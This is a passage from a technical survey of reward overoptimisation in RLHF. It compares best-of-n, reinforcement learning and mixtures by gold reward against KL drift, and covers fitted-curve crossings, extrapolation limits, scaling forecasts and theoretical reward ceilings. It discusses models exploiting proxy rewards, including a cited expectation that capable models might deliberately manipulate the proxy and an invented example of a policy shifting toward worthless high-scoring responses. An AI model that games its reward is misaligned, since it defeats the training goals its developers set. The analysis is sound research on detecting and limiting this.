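If a crossing remains after new seeds and equal tuning, the methods probably differ in how they improve and how they fail. Typically, one method gains less at first but can move further from the starting model before it overoptimises. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes BSPO, which is designed to keep the model to responses on which the reward model is reliable, instead of limiting drift in general. With the usual KL penalty, gold reward rose consistently only near the starting model, while BSPO avoided overoptimisation at larger divergences. The curves would cross only if BSPO also gained less at first, which the paper's discussion of this comparison doesn't report.

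*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why the ranking of two methods might reverse. It compares ordinary best-of-n with a soft version, which chooses among the n responses at random but favours those with high proxy reward. Ordinary best-of-n is preferable when there is no overoptimisation, and the soft version can give a better trade-off when there is. Reward models are usually more accurate near the reference policy, so ordinary best-of-n might lead at low drift and the soft version at high drift. But the analysis compares them at a fixed n, so it doesn't prove that their curves cross when plotted against drift.

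### Where fitted curves cross

Gao and colleagues fitted an equation to each of their two families of gold-reward curves. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the equations are

best-of-n: R = d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (α − β·ln d)

R is the gold reward, and α and β are fitted to the data separately for each curve. This β is unrelated to the penalty strength. Roughly, α describes how quickly gold reward rises, and β describes how strongly overoptimisation reduces it.

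A curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the height is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the peak score, but that is the value of d at the peak.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β·ln d − β, so the peak is at ln d = α/β − 1, where the height is β·d.

Two reinforcement-learning curves meet where α₁ − β₁·ln d = α₂ − β₂·ln d, which gives

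ln d = (α₁ − α₂) / (β₁ − β₂)

Two such curves with different β always cross exactly once, because every value of ln d corresponds to some positive d. Since the form of the curves guarantees a crossing, it matters only if it lies where both methods have runs.

The crossing point is also hard to determine precisely when the β values are close. Suppose the two methods have α values of 0.9 and 0.8, and the second has a β of 0.25. The table shows how the crossing point depends on the first method's β.

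| β of the first method | ln d at the crossing | Crossing point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.29 | 2.5 | 148 nats |
| 0.30 | 2.0 | 55 nats |
| 0.31 | 1.7 | 28 nats |

An error of 0.01 in one fitted number can move the crossing point by tens of nats because the two curves are close together over a wide range. For the same reason, choosing the wrong method in that range makes little difference to the result.

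If the β values are equal, the curves never cross. Gao and colleagues give an example in their analysis of retraining the reward model during training. If the reward model is retrained k times on newly collected labels, with an equal step in d each time, the equation gains an extra term, β·d·ln k. This has the same effect as raising α, so the new curve is higher at every level of drift. They assume that α and β stay the same in every round and that the steps in d add up. They expect the result to fail when k is large and the steps become too small.

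If the α values are equal, the curves meet at d = 1, or 1 nat. Gao and colleagues found that a single α worked for reinforcement learning against reward models of every size, so all of those fitted curves pass through the same point. Below 1 nat, ln d is negative, and the equation gives the highest gold reward to the curve with the largest β, which belongs to the smallest reward model. This reversal almost certainly comes from the equation, since a worse reward model is unlikely to give better results there.

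### Reinforcement learning against best-of-n

A reinforcement-learning curve and a best-of-n curve can cross twice. Whatever values the researchers fit, the equations put reinforcement learning ahead as d approaches zero, because −ln d grows without limit, and again at very large d, because ln d grows much more slowly than d. Best-of-n can lead only in between, and if it does, the curves cross at each end of that range.

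In an invented example, best-of-n has α = 1.2 and β = 0.2, and reinforcement learning has α = 0.8 and β = 0.25. The best-of-n curve reaches its peak gold reward of 1.80 at 9 nats, and the reinforcement-learning curve reaches its peak of 2.26 at 81 nats. The curves cross twice, at about 0.06 and 13 nats.

The crossing at 0.06 nats can be ignored. The reinforcement-learning equation has an infinite slope at zero, and Gao and colleagues say it probably doesn't hold there. They tried replacing ln d with ln(1 + d), which makes the slope finite, but the predictions were much worse at higher drift. Best-of-n also has no runs near that crossing, since even n = 2 gives 0.19 nats by the usual formula.

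Best-of-n would need about 1.2 million samples per prompt to reach the crossing at 13 nats. Gao and colleagues took it only as far as 10 nats, where it still leads reinforcement learning by 1.79 to 1.62. A plot of real runs would probably show best-of-n ahead until its curve stopped, and reinforcement learning continuing to a higher peak. The crossing would then be an extrapolation, no more reliable than the best-of-n equation is beyond its last run.

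### Choosing by the drift limit

A developer with a fixed drift limit is right to change methods at the crossing point if both curves are still rising there. In the example, best-of-n has already peaked by that point, so the developer can do better by stopping early.

| Drift limit | Best-of-n at the limit | Reinforcement learning at the limit | Best choice within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 nats | 1.60 | 1.25 | best-of-n at 4 nats |
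| 9 nats | 1.80 | 1.58 | best-of-n at 9 nats |
| 14 nats | 1.69 | 1.76 | best-of-n at 9 nats |
| 25 nats | 1.00 | 1.99 | reinforcement learning at 25 nats |

At 14 nats, reinforcement learning scores higher than best-of-n at the same drift, but best-of-n at 9 nats beats both. Reinforcement learning is the better choice only if the drift limit is above about 15.5 nats, where it first exceeds the 1.80 that best-of-n scores at 9 nats. A developer who can't measure true quality won't know to stop at 9 nats. If they always use all the drift the limit allows, they should switch to reinforcement learning when the limit passes 13 nats, where the curves cross.

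The sampling budget also affects when to switch methods. With 100 samples per prompt, best-of-n reaches only 3.6 nats and a gold reward of 1.56. Reinforcement learning passes that reward at about 8.6 nats, so a developer with this budget should switch to reinforcement learning there, well before the curves cross.

A developer who has to choose a method before knowing the limit can give each possible limit a probability and compare the methods' average scores. Suppose the limit is equally likely to be 4 or 25 nats. Best-of-n would score 1.60 at 4 nats and 1.80 at 25, an average of 1.70. Reinforcement learning would score 1.25 and 1.99, an average of 1.62. Best-of-n is the better choice unless the chance of the 25-nat limit is above about 65%. This average weights each limit by how likely the developer thinks it is, which an average over the plotted range does not do.

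### Using both methods

A developer can also keep both models and choose between them at random. Researchers have long done something similar with classifiers, which they compare using ROC curves. An ROC curve plots the share of true cases a classifier catches against its rate of false alarms. *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* (Provost and Fawcett, 2001) examines what to do when these curves cross.

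One of their examples has 100 cases, half of them positive, and two programs that rank the cases from most to least likely to be positive. Program X recognises 20 of the positives and puts them at the top, while Program Y recognises 20 of the negatives and puts them at the bottom. Both rank the remaining 80 cases at random. X is better for picking fewer than 50 cases from the top, and Y for picking more than 50. At exactly 50, each finds about 31 positives.

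The user can do better by tossing a fair coin for each case to decide whether to follow X's top 20 or Y's top 80. This picks 50 cases on average. X's top 20 contains 20 positives and Y's top 80 contains all 50, so the user finds 35 positives on average, about four more than with either program alone. Provost and Fawcett prove that a suitably weighted coin can reach any point on the straight line between two classifiers.

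The same method works for language models. For each prompt, use model 1 with probability w and model 2 otherwise. The average reward is exactly w·R₁ + (1 − w)·R₂. The drift is no more than the same average of the two models' drifts, which we can prove by rewriting the definition of KL divergence as

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ q(y) · f( p(y)/q(y) ), with f(t) = t·ln t

The second derivative of f is 1/t, which is always positive, so f curves upwards. For a function like this, the value at an average of two points is never more than the average of the values:

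f( w·t₁ + (1 − w)·t₂ ) ≤ w·f(t₁) + (1 − w)·f(t₂)

For each response y, let t₁ and t₂ be the two models' probabilities of y divided by the reference policy's. Multiplying both sides by q(y) and adding up over all responses gives

KL(mixture ‖ q) ≤ w·KL(p₁ ‖ q) + (1 − w)·KL(p₂ ‖ q)

This holds for every prompt, so it also holds on average over prompts.

The mixture's drift can be well below the average of the two models' drifts. In the earlier yes-or-no example, a model that always gives the same answer has drifted 0.69 nats. An equal mixture of a model that always answers "yes" and one that always answers "no" behaves exactly like the reference policy, so its drift is zero. But mixing two models can put drift at most 0.69 nats below the average, so at high drift the mixture lies almost on the straight line between them.

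A developer can therefore reach any point on a straight line between two runs, whichever methods produced them. Adding these lines to the pooled runs gives the concave envelope, the lowest curve that lies on or above every run and never bends upwards. The developer has to plot the envelope against KL divergence itself, because a line that is straight on that axis isn't straight on a square-root scale.

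In the example, the best line joins best-of-n at about 8 nats to reinforcement learning at about 29 nats. Using reinforcement learning for 24% of prompts and best-of-n for the rest gives at most 13 nats of drift and an average reward of 1.85. Either method alone scores 1.73 at 13 nats. But the mixture scores only 0.05 more than best-of-n does at its peak, which may not be worth the extra work.

A developer with no fixed limit on drift can use the same line if they subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each nat. The line rises by about 0.012 per nat. If the penalty is larger than that, the best choice is best-of-n at 8 nats or less, and if it is smaller, the best choice is reinforcement learning at 29 nats or more. Running either method at 13 nats, where the curves cross, is not the best choice at any penalty. Provost and Fawcett choose between classifiers in the same way, using a line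 whose slope depends on how common the positives are and on the penalty for each kind of error.

Classifiers' curves often cross. Provost and Fawcett report that one classifier dominated in only one of ten datasets they had studied with Ron Kohavi, and in none of six medical datasets studied by Andrew Bradley. Nobody seems to have made a similar count for language model training methods.

### When a mixture doesn't help

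Running two models costs more than running one. In the example, best-of-n at 8 nats also needs about 8,100 samples for each prompt it handles. Users may notice that answers to similar questions differ in style, and developers have two models to test and debug.

The estimated gain may also be too high, because the concave envelope, like any envelope, tends to include runs that scored well by chance. Provost and Fawcett assume that each classifier's performance has been estimated well, and warn researchers to check that the differences between curves are meaningful. A developer can reduce the problem by using one set of prompts to choose the two models and another to measure them again.

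Mixing also controls only averages. If forgetting grows with the square of drift, an equal mixture of trained models at 4 and 16 nats forgets 36% more than a single model at 10 nats, because the model at 16 nats forgets so much. The mixture meets a 10-nat limit on average drift, but doesn't protect older skills as well as intended.

The problem is worse when a single bad answer can do serious harm. Suppose the model at 29 nats gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in 1,000, and best-of-n at 8 nats never does. The mixture still gives one about every 4,200 prompts, and a user who repeats a risky question will eventually get an answer from the 29-nat model. A developer who can't accept any dangerous answers has to rule out the 29-nat model, even as part of a mixture that does well on average.

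## When can a fitted curve be trusted beyond the observed runs?

Gao and colleagues tested their best-of-n equation, R = d · (α − β·d), by using it to forecast new results. They chose the equation when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, so they couldn't have shaped it to suit later results. They then sampled up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and report that the equation predicted the new results accurately.

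How far that forecast extrapolates depends on the axis. KL divergence rose by about 70%, but its square root, d, rose by only 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2. The equation is written in terms of d, so 30% is probably the fairest measure.

Their test for reinforcement learning was weaker. They fitted α and β to the low-drift part of each curve and compared the result with the rest. But they had already chosen the equation's form by trying several on all their curves, and had rejected the ln(1 + d) version partly because it forecast poorly. The test therefore shows that early runs can determine the coefficients once someone knows which equation suits the whole curve.

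They also tried d · (α − β·d^γ), which has an extra coefficient. The best fits had a small γ, at which this equation can take almost the same shape as the logarithmic one. It is mildly reassuring that the more flexible equation gave nearly the same result.

An equation that works for gold reward can fail for a different score from the same runs. Gao and colleagues' equations worked less well for proxy reward, and when they extended those fits to higher drift, the forecasts were consistently too low. For best-of-n, the proxy scores looked like a straight line when plotted against d, but a straight line fitted them poorly.

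### Equations that agree until the runs stop

A good fit to existing runs is much weaker evidence than a successful forecast. Rafailov and colleagues fitted the logarithmic equation to their win rates for DPO, IPO and SLiC, and the equation's typical error was half that of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, like the best-of-n equation, fitted about as well as the logarithmic equation. The fits therefore don't show whether quality at high drift falls slowly, as in the logarithmic equation, or quickly, as in the quadratic in d.

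The difference can be large. The invented coefficients below make the two curves meet at 4 and 16 nats.

| Drift | d · (1 − 0.4·ln d) | d · (1 − 0.1386·d) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 nats | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| 9 nats | 1.68 | 1.75 |
| 16 nats | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| 25 nats | 1.78 | 1.54 |
| 36 nats | 1.70 | 1.01 |
| 64 nats | 1.35 | −0.87 |

Between 4 and 16 nats, the curves differ by at most about 0.07. They peak at nearly the same reward, the first at 1.79 at 20 nats and the second at 1.80 at 13 nats. At 64 nats, the first curve still has three-quarters of its peak reward, while the second has fallen well below the reference policy's reward.

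Real fits would be even harder to tell apart, because a researcher would adjust both equations to the same data. If we choose the quadratic's coefficients to follow the logarithmic curve as closely as possible from 4 to 16 nats, the largest gap in that range shrinks to about 0.03, but the quadratic still gives −0.81 at 64 nats. More runs between 4 and 16 nats would be a slow way to choose between the equations, whereas one run at 36 nats, where they differ by about 0.7, would probably be enough.

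In case 3 of the invented figures, method A has runs at 2, 4 and 8 nats, but only method B has a run at 16 nats, with a score of 0.75. We can fit three equations to A's runs by least squares, use each to forecast A's score at 16 nats, and compare the forecast with B's score.

| Equation fitted to A | Largest miss on A's own runs | Forecast for A at 16 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic in d | 0.05 | 0.84 |
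| Quadratic in d | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| Quadratic in KL divergence | 0.00 | −0.40 |

The first two forecasts put A ahead of B at 16 nats, and the third puts it far behind. The third equation passes exactly through A's runs, but that can easily be luck, because each equation has two adjustable coefficients and A has only three runs. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05, as in the earlier examples, misses of 0.04 or 0.05 on single runs are ordinary.

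Rafailov and colleagues' results favour the first two equations, since the quadratic in KL had twice the error on real offline runs. This is a reason to expect A to keep improving, but the evidence comes from other experiments, and we can't tell from A's own three runs whether it will.

### Forecasts of score against compute

Researchers also extrapolate curves that have compute on the horizontal axis. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how far such forecasts work. They trained models mainly on maths problems whose answers a program can check, and measured the share of correct answers on 1,000 problems kept out of training. They then fitted a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve:

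R(C) = R₀ + (L − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^s)

C is the compute used so far and R₀ is the starting score. L is the ceiling the score approaches, and M is the compute at which the model has made half its eventual gain. The exponent s controls how steeply the score rises, and Khatri and colleagues treat it as a measure of efficiency.

The table shows three of their tests. In each, they fitted the curve to the early part of a run and compared it with the rest. The last column, calculated from their fitted coefficients, gives the share of the total gain the model had made by the end of the fitted part and by the end of the test.

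| Model | Fitted up to | Tested up to | Share of gain made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, largest run | 50,000 GPU-hours | 100,000 GPU-hours | 93%, then 98% |
| Llama-4 Scout, a larger model | 16,000 GPU-hours | 45,000 GPU-hours | 90%, then 98% |
| 8 billion parameters, standard run | 8,000 GPU-hours | 16,000 GPU-hours | 90%, then 97% |

The forecasts matched the later results closely, but little change was left to predict because each model had already made at least 90% of its gain when the test began. In the largest run, a forecast of no further change would have been off by at most 0.03.

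Finding the right ceiling was harder. Researchers usually fit a power law to pre-training curves. When Khatri and colleagues fitted one to the largest run, using the data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, it gave a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean that the model eventually solves every problem. But the score levelled off near 0.65. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the power law's ceiling to 0.74, while the sigmoid gave 0.645 both times. Refitting to a different part of the run takes little compute, and here it would have shown that the power law's ceiling was unreliable before anyone trained further.

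Khatri and colleagues give this run as one of their reasons for choosing the sigmoid, so other runs are a better test of it. They trained without a drift penalty and didn't plot score against drift. A sigmoid of this kind can only rise towards its ceiling, so it suits a score that training optimises directly but can't describe one that falls through overoptimisation.

### Methods that start slowly and finish ahead

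Khatri and colleagues wanted these forecasts mainly to help choose between methods, because some methods that lead at low compute fall behind at higher compute. For example, they raised the response length limit from about 14,000 to about 32,000 tokens. Early progress was slower, and M rose from about 2,500 to 11,300 GPU-hours, but the fitted ceiling rose from 0.610 to 0.645. Larger batches had a similar effect.

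Finding where the two curves cross also requires the starting score. With an invented starting score of 0.30, they cross at about 35,000 GPU-hours, but that estimate is very sensitive to the ceilings. Khatri and colleagues used three repeats of one run to estimate the error in a fitted ceiling at about 0.02. If the higher ceiling is really 0.665, the crossing moves to about 27,000 GPU-hours, and if it is 0.625, to about 54,000. If it is 0.625 and the other ceiling is really 0.630, the run with longer responses never catches up.

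In the actual experiment, the method did catch up, and the fitted curve had correctly predicted its higher score. It can therefore be possible to predict which of two methods will score higher at high compute without being able to predict where their curves will cross.

### An outside test of two laws

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the sigmoid against a log-linear law, under which the score rises by the same amount each time compute doubles. Both laws came from earlier work, so neither had been chosen to suit the new runs. Cheng and colleagues trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 48,000 maths problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both laws up to step 200, then continued training to step 350, which used nearly twice the compute.

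The log-linear and sigmoid laws were often almost indistinguishable over the fitted range, up to step 200, but diverged afterwards. The maths-only run stayed closer to the log-linear law. The run with coding problems levelled off, and the sigmoid matched it better on the maths and planning tests. The fits gave little basis for predicting this difference.

The forecasts were reliable on maths tests up to about twice the fitted compute, but less reliable on coding and planning. Even within the fitted range, the curves accounted for less of the variation in scores on coding and planning (85% to 93%) than on maths (92% to 99%). The average over five tests was smoother than some of the individual results, so a good forecast of the average doesn't guarantee a good forecast of each skill.

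The fitted ceilings were also unreliable. On LiveCodeBench, a coding test, the model trained on both kinds of problem scored 0.367 at step 200. The sigmoid's ceiling was 0.485, about 12 percentage points above that score, when Cheng and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours, but 0.380, about one point above it, when they measured compute in training steps.

Cheng and colleagues offer a theoretical reason why both laws fit the same runs so well. In a simplified model of how training changes the choice of reasoning strategy, they prove that each law is a good approximation over a short stretch of training. The error bound grows roughly with the square of the stretch's length, measured by how much the probability of choosing a valid strategy has risen. The proof gives no guarantee outside that stretch, so it doesn't support using either law for long-range forecasts.

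### More flexible curves

Using a more flexible curve to avoid choosing an equation can go wrong, as Duanmu, Liu and colleagues (2019) show in *Characterizing Generalized Rate-Distortion Performance of Video Coding*. They compressed 1,000 videos with two codecs at 540 combinations of bitrate and resolution, and scored the quality of each result from 0 to 100. They then tried to reconstruct all of a video's scores from a small sample.

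Fixed formulas did badly. With 30 measurements, the typical error was 9 points for a logarithmic formula and nearly 14 for a reciprocal one. Duanmu and colleagues' own method combines common curve shapes learned from other videos and assumes that quality never falls as bitrate rises. Its typical error was 0.7 points with eight measurements.

They then dropped that assumption and let the number of shapes grow with the number of measurements. With 5 measurements, the typical error was 0.7 points and the worst was 27. With 30, the typical error rose to 4.5 and the worst to 151, on a scale that goes up to 100. The extra data made the curve worse because each new measurement also gave it more freedom to swing between the measured points. These errors were all within the range of settings studied, and measurements constrain such a curve even less outside that range.

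The assumption that made the method work can't be applied to reward curves, because they can turn down. Learning typical shapes from many earlier curves might still help, if researchers published enough of them. But shapes learned from one codec were less accurate for the other. With eight measurements, the typical error was 0.9 points when one codec's shapes were applied to the other, and 1.9 points in the reverse case. Shapes learned from PPO might likewise fit a new training method's curves poorly.

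### Sudden drops

Extrapolating a fitted curve assumes that whatever shaped the early results will also shape later ones. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, but expected that more capable models might one day do so. They warned that their equations could then no longer hold. They also cite a 2022 study by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt that found phase transitions, or abrupt shifts, in some reinforcement-learning environments.

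A drop can look sudden even when the training method stays the same. Suppose the reference policy produces one particular worthless response once in a million tries, the proxy scores that response very highly, and the response's odds grow tenfold every 100 training steps.

| Training steps | Share of worthless responses | Drift this adds |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.1% | 0.01 nats |
| 400 | 1% | 0.08 nats |
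| 500 | 9% | 0.95 nats |
| 600 | 50% | 6.2 nats |
| 700 | 91% | 12.3 nats |

A curve fitted to the first 400 steps would barely show the problem, because 99% of the responses are still normal at that point. By step 700, 90% are worthless. The same fall is gradual when plotted against drift, because making such a rare response common takes about 12 nats of drift. In this example, a forecast based on drift would give more warning than one based on training steps.

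Early signs of a problem are hard to see in the average reward. At 300 steps the average has fallen by only 0.1%, but a researcher who reads 3,000 responses can expect to find about three worthless ones. If all three have the same flaw and high proxy scores, they have good reason not to trust the fitted curve much further.

Khatri and colleagues found that responses hitting the length limit were a warning sign of another kind of failure. When 10% to 15% of responses did so, training usually became unstable, and performance fell and didn't recover unless someone intervened. A version of GRPO broke down this way after about 6,000 GPU-hours. Runs with another loss, GSPO, sometimes lost performance suddenly partway through training. The researchers looked for a bug but didn't find one.

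These were failures of the training process, with no sign that the models were exploiting a reward. They still limit what we can conclude from the successful forecasts, because those forecasts were for methods that stayed stable. A developer who fits a sigmoid to a new method doesn't yet know whether that method will stay stable too.

Abrupt changes can also be improvements. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models of all sizes did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, but improved with more data beyond that point. A trend fitted only to the smaller datasets would have made collecting more comparisons look pointless.

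### When a forecast is justified

A forecast is most convincing when the researcher chose the equation before seeing the runs that test it. Someone who tries ten equations and keeps the one that best predicts the withheld runs has, in effect, fitted those runs too, and needs new ones for a fair test. Researchers can avoid this problem by taking the equation from earlier work, as Cheng and colleagues did, or by writing down the equation and its forecast before starting the longer run.

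The test should also extrapolate about as far as the claim does. To support a claim at 16 nats with runs that end at 8, a researcher could fit the runs up to 4 nats and see whether they predict the score at 8. For method A in case 3, the logarithmic equation fitted this way predicts 0.81 at 8 nats, but A scored 0.60. This miss is weak evidence against the equation, because three single runs are too few for a useful test. With a standard deviation of 0.05 between seeds, the prediction has a standard error of 0.17.

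Competing equations don't need to predict the same scores, as long as they rank the methods in the same order. Cheng and colleagues' two runs illustrate this, although they differ in training data, not in method. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, their fitted coefficients put the run trained with coding problems about 7 to 17 percentage points ahead at twice the fitted compute, whichever law we use for each run.

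Further out, the order depends on the choice of law. If both runs follow the same law, the run with coding problems stays ahead. But the later checkpoints suggested that the maths-only run was following the log-linear law and the other run the sigmoid. If that continued, the maths-only run would catch up at about 36,000 GPU-hours, roughly nine times the fitted compute. The forecast of the order is therefore reasonable at twice the fitted compute, but not at ten times.

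Researchers should also state the uncertainty of the difference between the methods, since two curves can each fit well and still leave it unclear which method is better. One way to estimate it is to resample each method's seeds many times, each time refitting both curves and recording the gap at the drift level of interest. In case 3, even if the logarithmic equation is right, the standard error of A's curve grows from about 0.05 at 8 nats to 0.13 at 16 and 0.28 at 32. A's forecast lead over B at 16 nats is 0.09, with a 95% interval of −0.18 to 0.35. That interval covers only the noise in the runs and leaves out uncertainty about the choice of equation, which moved A's forecast from 0.84 to −0.40.

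Finally, there should be no particular reason to expect a change in what drives the results beyond the observed runs. The fit can't establish this, so judging it requires knowing the method and reading the model's responses. If a problem is foreseeable, such as responses approaching a length limit, the forecast should not extend as far.

By these standards, a small extension of Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve is reasonable. Going from 10 to 13 nats would raise d by 14%, about half the distance over which the equation has already worked, and the samples would still come from the same reference policy. Going to 20 nats would raise d by 41%, which is further than the earlier test went. It would also take more than a billion samples per prompt, which could include high-scoring responses unlike any in the runs used for the fit.

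## What can be said about the missing range without fitting a curve?

Some limits on the missing range don't depend on choosing an equation. For any training method, the spread of the reference policy's rewards restricts how much reward a model can gain at a given drift.

### A ceiling from the reference policy

If the rewards of the reference policy's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a model that has drifted K nats from that policy can gain at most σ√(2K) in average reward. This limit is 4σ at 8 nats and about 5.7σ at 16.

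The proof starts from an inequality that holds for any trained model p, reference policy q and function f of the response:

average of f under p ≤ KL(p ‖ q) + ln( average of e^f under q )

This holds because the average of e^f under q equals the average of (q/p)·e^f under p, and the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. So the logarithm of the average of e^f under q is at least the average of f − ln(p/q) under p, which is the average of f under p minus the KL divergence.

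Now let f be t·(r − μ), where r is the reward, μ is the reference policy's average reward and t is any positive number. For a normal distribution, the average of e^f under q is e^(t²σ²/2). The inequality becomes

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where the right-hand side equals σ√(2K).

The proof also works for rewards that aren't exactly normal, as long as they are sub-Gaussian, meaning that the average of e^f is at most e^(t²σ²/2) for every t. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves the ceiling under this condition and points out that a better algorithm can't exceed it. The ceiling applies to both gold and proxy reward, provided σ describes the reward in question.

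The ceiling rarely shows which of two methods is better, because it is the same for both and usually far above their scores. If σ is 0.3 in case 3 of the invented figures, the ceiling at 16 nats is 1.70. Method B scores 0.75 there, so method A could be well ahead or well behind. The ceiling is even less useful for win rates. Any score between 0 and 1 is sub-Gaussian with σ = 0.5, so for a win rate that starts at 50%, the ceiling reaches 100% at only half a nat.

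The ceiling can settle a comparison when an observed method comes close to it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives the exact limit for this purpose. The best policy at a given drift multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(r/λ), where r is the response's reward and λ is the strength of the drift penalty, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Researchers can therefore estimate the limit without training, by sampling from the reference policy and reweighting the samples. For normally distributed rewards, the exact limit on the gain in average reward is σ√(2K), where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the reference policy and K is the drift.

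Monteiro Paes and colleagues did this with 10,000 samples per prompt, on a summarisation task and a safety task. Best-of-n was on or near the limit at every n up to 10,000. The best PPO and GRPO runs from an extensive sweep were well below the limit at every drift tested. So no other method could beat best-of-n by much at the same drift on these tasks. But the comparison uses the reward that the methods optimised, so it doesn't show which would have the higher gold reward.

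The estimate also stops at about the same drift as best-of-n. Reweighting 10,000 samples can't produce an estimated drift above ln 10,000, or about 9.2 nats, however small λ becomes. Monteiro Paes and colleagues list slow convergence at high drift among their method's limitations.

### A ceiling from the amount of data

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues derived a ceiling that more drift can't raise. In their model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward. Each prompt makes each response a suitable answer with probability p, so p measures how far preference data collected for one prompt is relevant to another. If researchers collect M comparisons, the gain is at most

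σ√( 2·ln(1 + 2pM) )

The proof is similar to the earlier one. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The data carry no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. Let Z be the lead of the best suitable response in the data, or zero if none is better than average. The gain can't exceed the expected value of Z. The average of e^(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM)·e^(t²σ²/2), because e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of the corresponding terms for the suitable responses. Taking logarithms and choosing the best t gives the same formula as before, with ln(1 + 2pM) in place of K.

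With 100,000 comparisons and p = 1, the data ceiling is about 4.9σ at any drift. The drift ceiling reaches that value at 12.2 nats, so drifting further cannot help in this model. If p is 0.001, the data ceiling is 3.3σ, and the two ceilings meet at 5.3 nats.

Noisy labels don't raise the ceiling. Aouad and colleagues also show that, for large budgets, a well-chosen dataset can achieve a gain within a factor of about √2 of the ceiling. The dataset compares every pair among about √(2M) responses, which reveals their full ranking, and a policy can then pick the highest-ranked response that suits the prompt.

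The experiments used reward models trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Each model was tested on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses per prompt, using best-of-n and a reweighting of the same responses, and the highest gold reward was recorded. Across model sizes and with both clean and noisy labels, the fitted curve a + b·√(ln M) accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in the results.

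This supports the predicted slow growth, but it doesn't test the height of the ceiling, because a and b were free to take any value. For the smallest reward models, a fit in ln M did about as well. The number of prompts also grew with M, from 2 to 1,000, so some of the improvement may come from more varied prompts. Best-of-n reached only about 8 nats by the usual formula, and nobody trained a policy, so the experiments don't cover the high drifts that are often missing from a plot.

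The model's ceiling also depends on the assumption that rewards are independent. A real reward model can use a few comparisons to learn that people dislike rude answers, then apply this to thousands of answers that nobody compared, so real methods might exceed the ceiling.

Even if the ceiling holds, it seldom distinguishes between methods trained on the same comparisons. An online method that collects more labels has a higher ceiling, but doubling the number of labels, M, from 100,000 to 200,000 raises it only from 4.9σ to 5.1σ.

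### When extreme rewards are too common

These ceilings depend on extreme rewards being rare. If extreme rewards are somewhat more common, Mroueh's ceiling gains an extra term proportional to K. If the reward distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme reward falls more slowly than any exponential, there is no ceiling.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a model can then reach any average proxy reward with arbitrarily little drift. Suppose the chance of a proxy reward above t is 1/t², so one response in a trillion scores above a million. A model that gives such a response once in 100,000 times raises its average proxy reward by about 10 or more. Its drift is only about 0.00015 nats, and its true quality is almost unchanged because nearly all its responses are the same as before.

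A high proxy reward therefore does not guarantee that the gold reward has improved, even when the drift is small. If the gold reward is sub-Gaussian, the σ√(2K) ceiling still applies to it, but a heavy-tailed error in the proxy can leave the gold reward near its starting value.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, the best policy's true quality grows without limit as the drift penalty weakens. Any fall in gold reward would then be temporary. They say that independence probably doesn't hold in practice, so the result doesn't put a lower bound on real methods' gold reward in the missing range.

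The tests covered two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Most of the reward distributions looked close to normal, and one result was ambiguous. A search for token sequences that the larger reward model scored unusually highly found a best score of 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the reference policy was extremely unlikely to produce that sequence. A model that used it for 1% of its answers would drift more than 13 nats from the reference policy and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. These results are reassuring about the two reward models, but samples of 16,000 to 30,000 sequences contain few of the very rare responses that matter here.

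### A ceiling from the shape of the curve

The shape of a method's own curve can give a lower and more useful ceiling. If the curve is concave, meaning its slope never increases, it can't rise above the straight line through the last two runs at any point beyond them.

Suppose a method wins 60% of comparisons at 4 nats and 66% at 9, a gain of 1.2 points per nat. At 20 nats it can win at most 66 + 11 × 1.2 = 79.2%. A rival that wins 90% at 20 nats is therefore ahead there, even though nobody ran the first method at that drift.

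Errors in the two win rates greatly affect the line. If each has a standard error of 1 point, the ceiling at 20 nats has a standard error of 3.9 points. A rival measured with the same precision would need a win rate of about 86% before we could be confident it was ahead.

In case 3, method A gains 0.10 between 4 and 8 nats, so by concavity it can score at most 0.80 at 16 nats, where B scores 0.75. We still can't tell which is better there, but if the scores are accurate, a developer who picks B loses at most 0.05. With single runs and a standard deviation of 0.05 between seeds, the 0.80 limit has a standard error of 0.18, so it isn't much use without several seeds.

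The concavity assumption sets no lower bound on A's score at 16 nats. A developer who can stop early can still get A's score of 0.60 at 8 nats.

The best possible curve is always concave, because a developer can mix any two models. Suppose a model at 20 nats won 85%. A developer who used it for 5 prompts in 16, and the 4-nat model for the rest, would win 67.8% with a drift of at most 9 nats. So if 66% is the best possible result at 9 nats, no model can win 85% at 20 nats.

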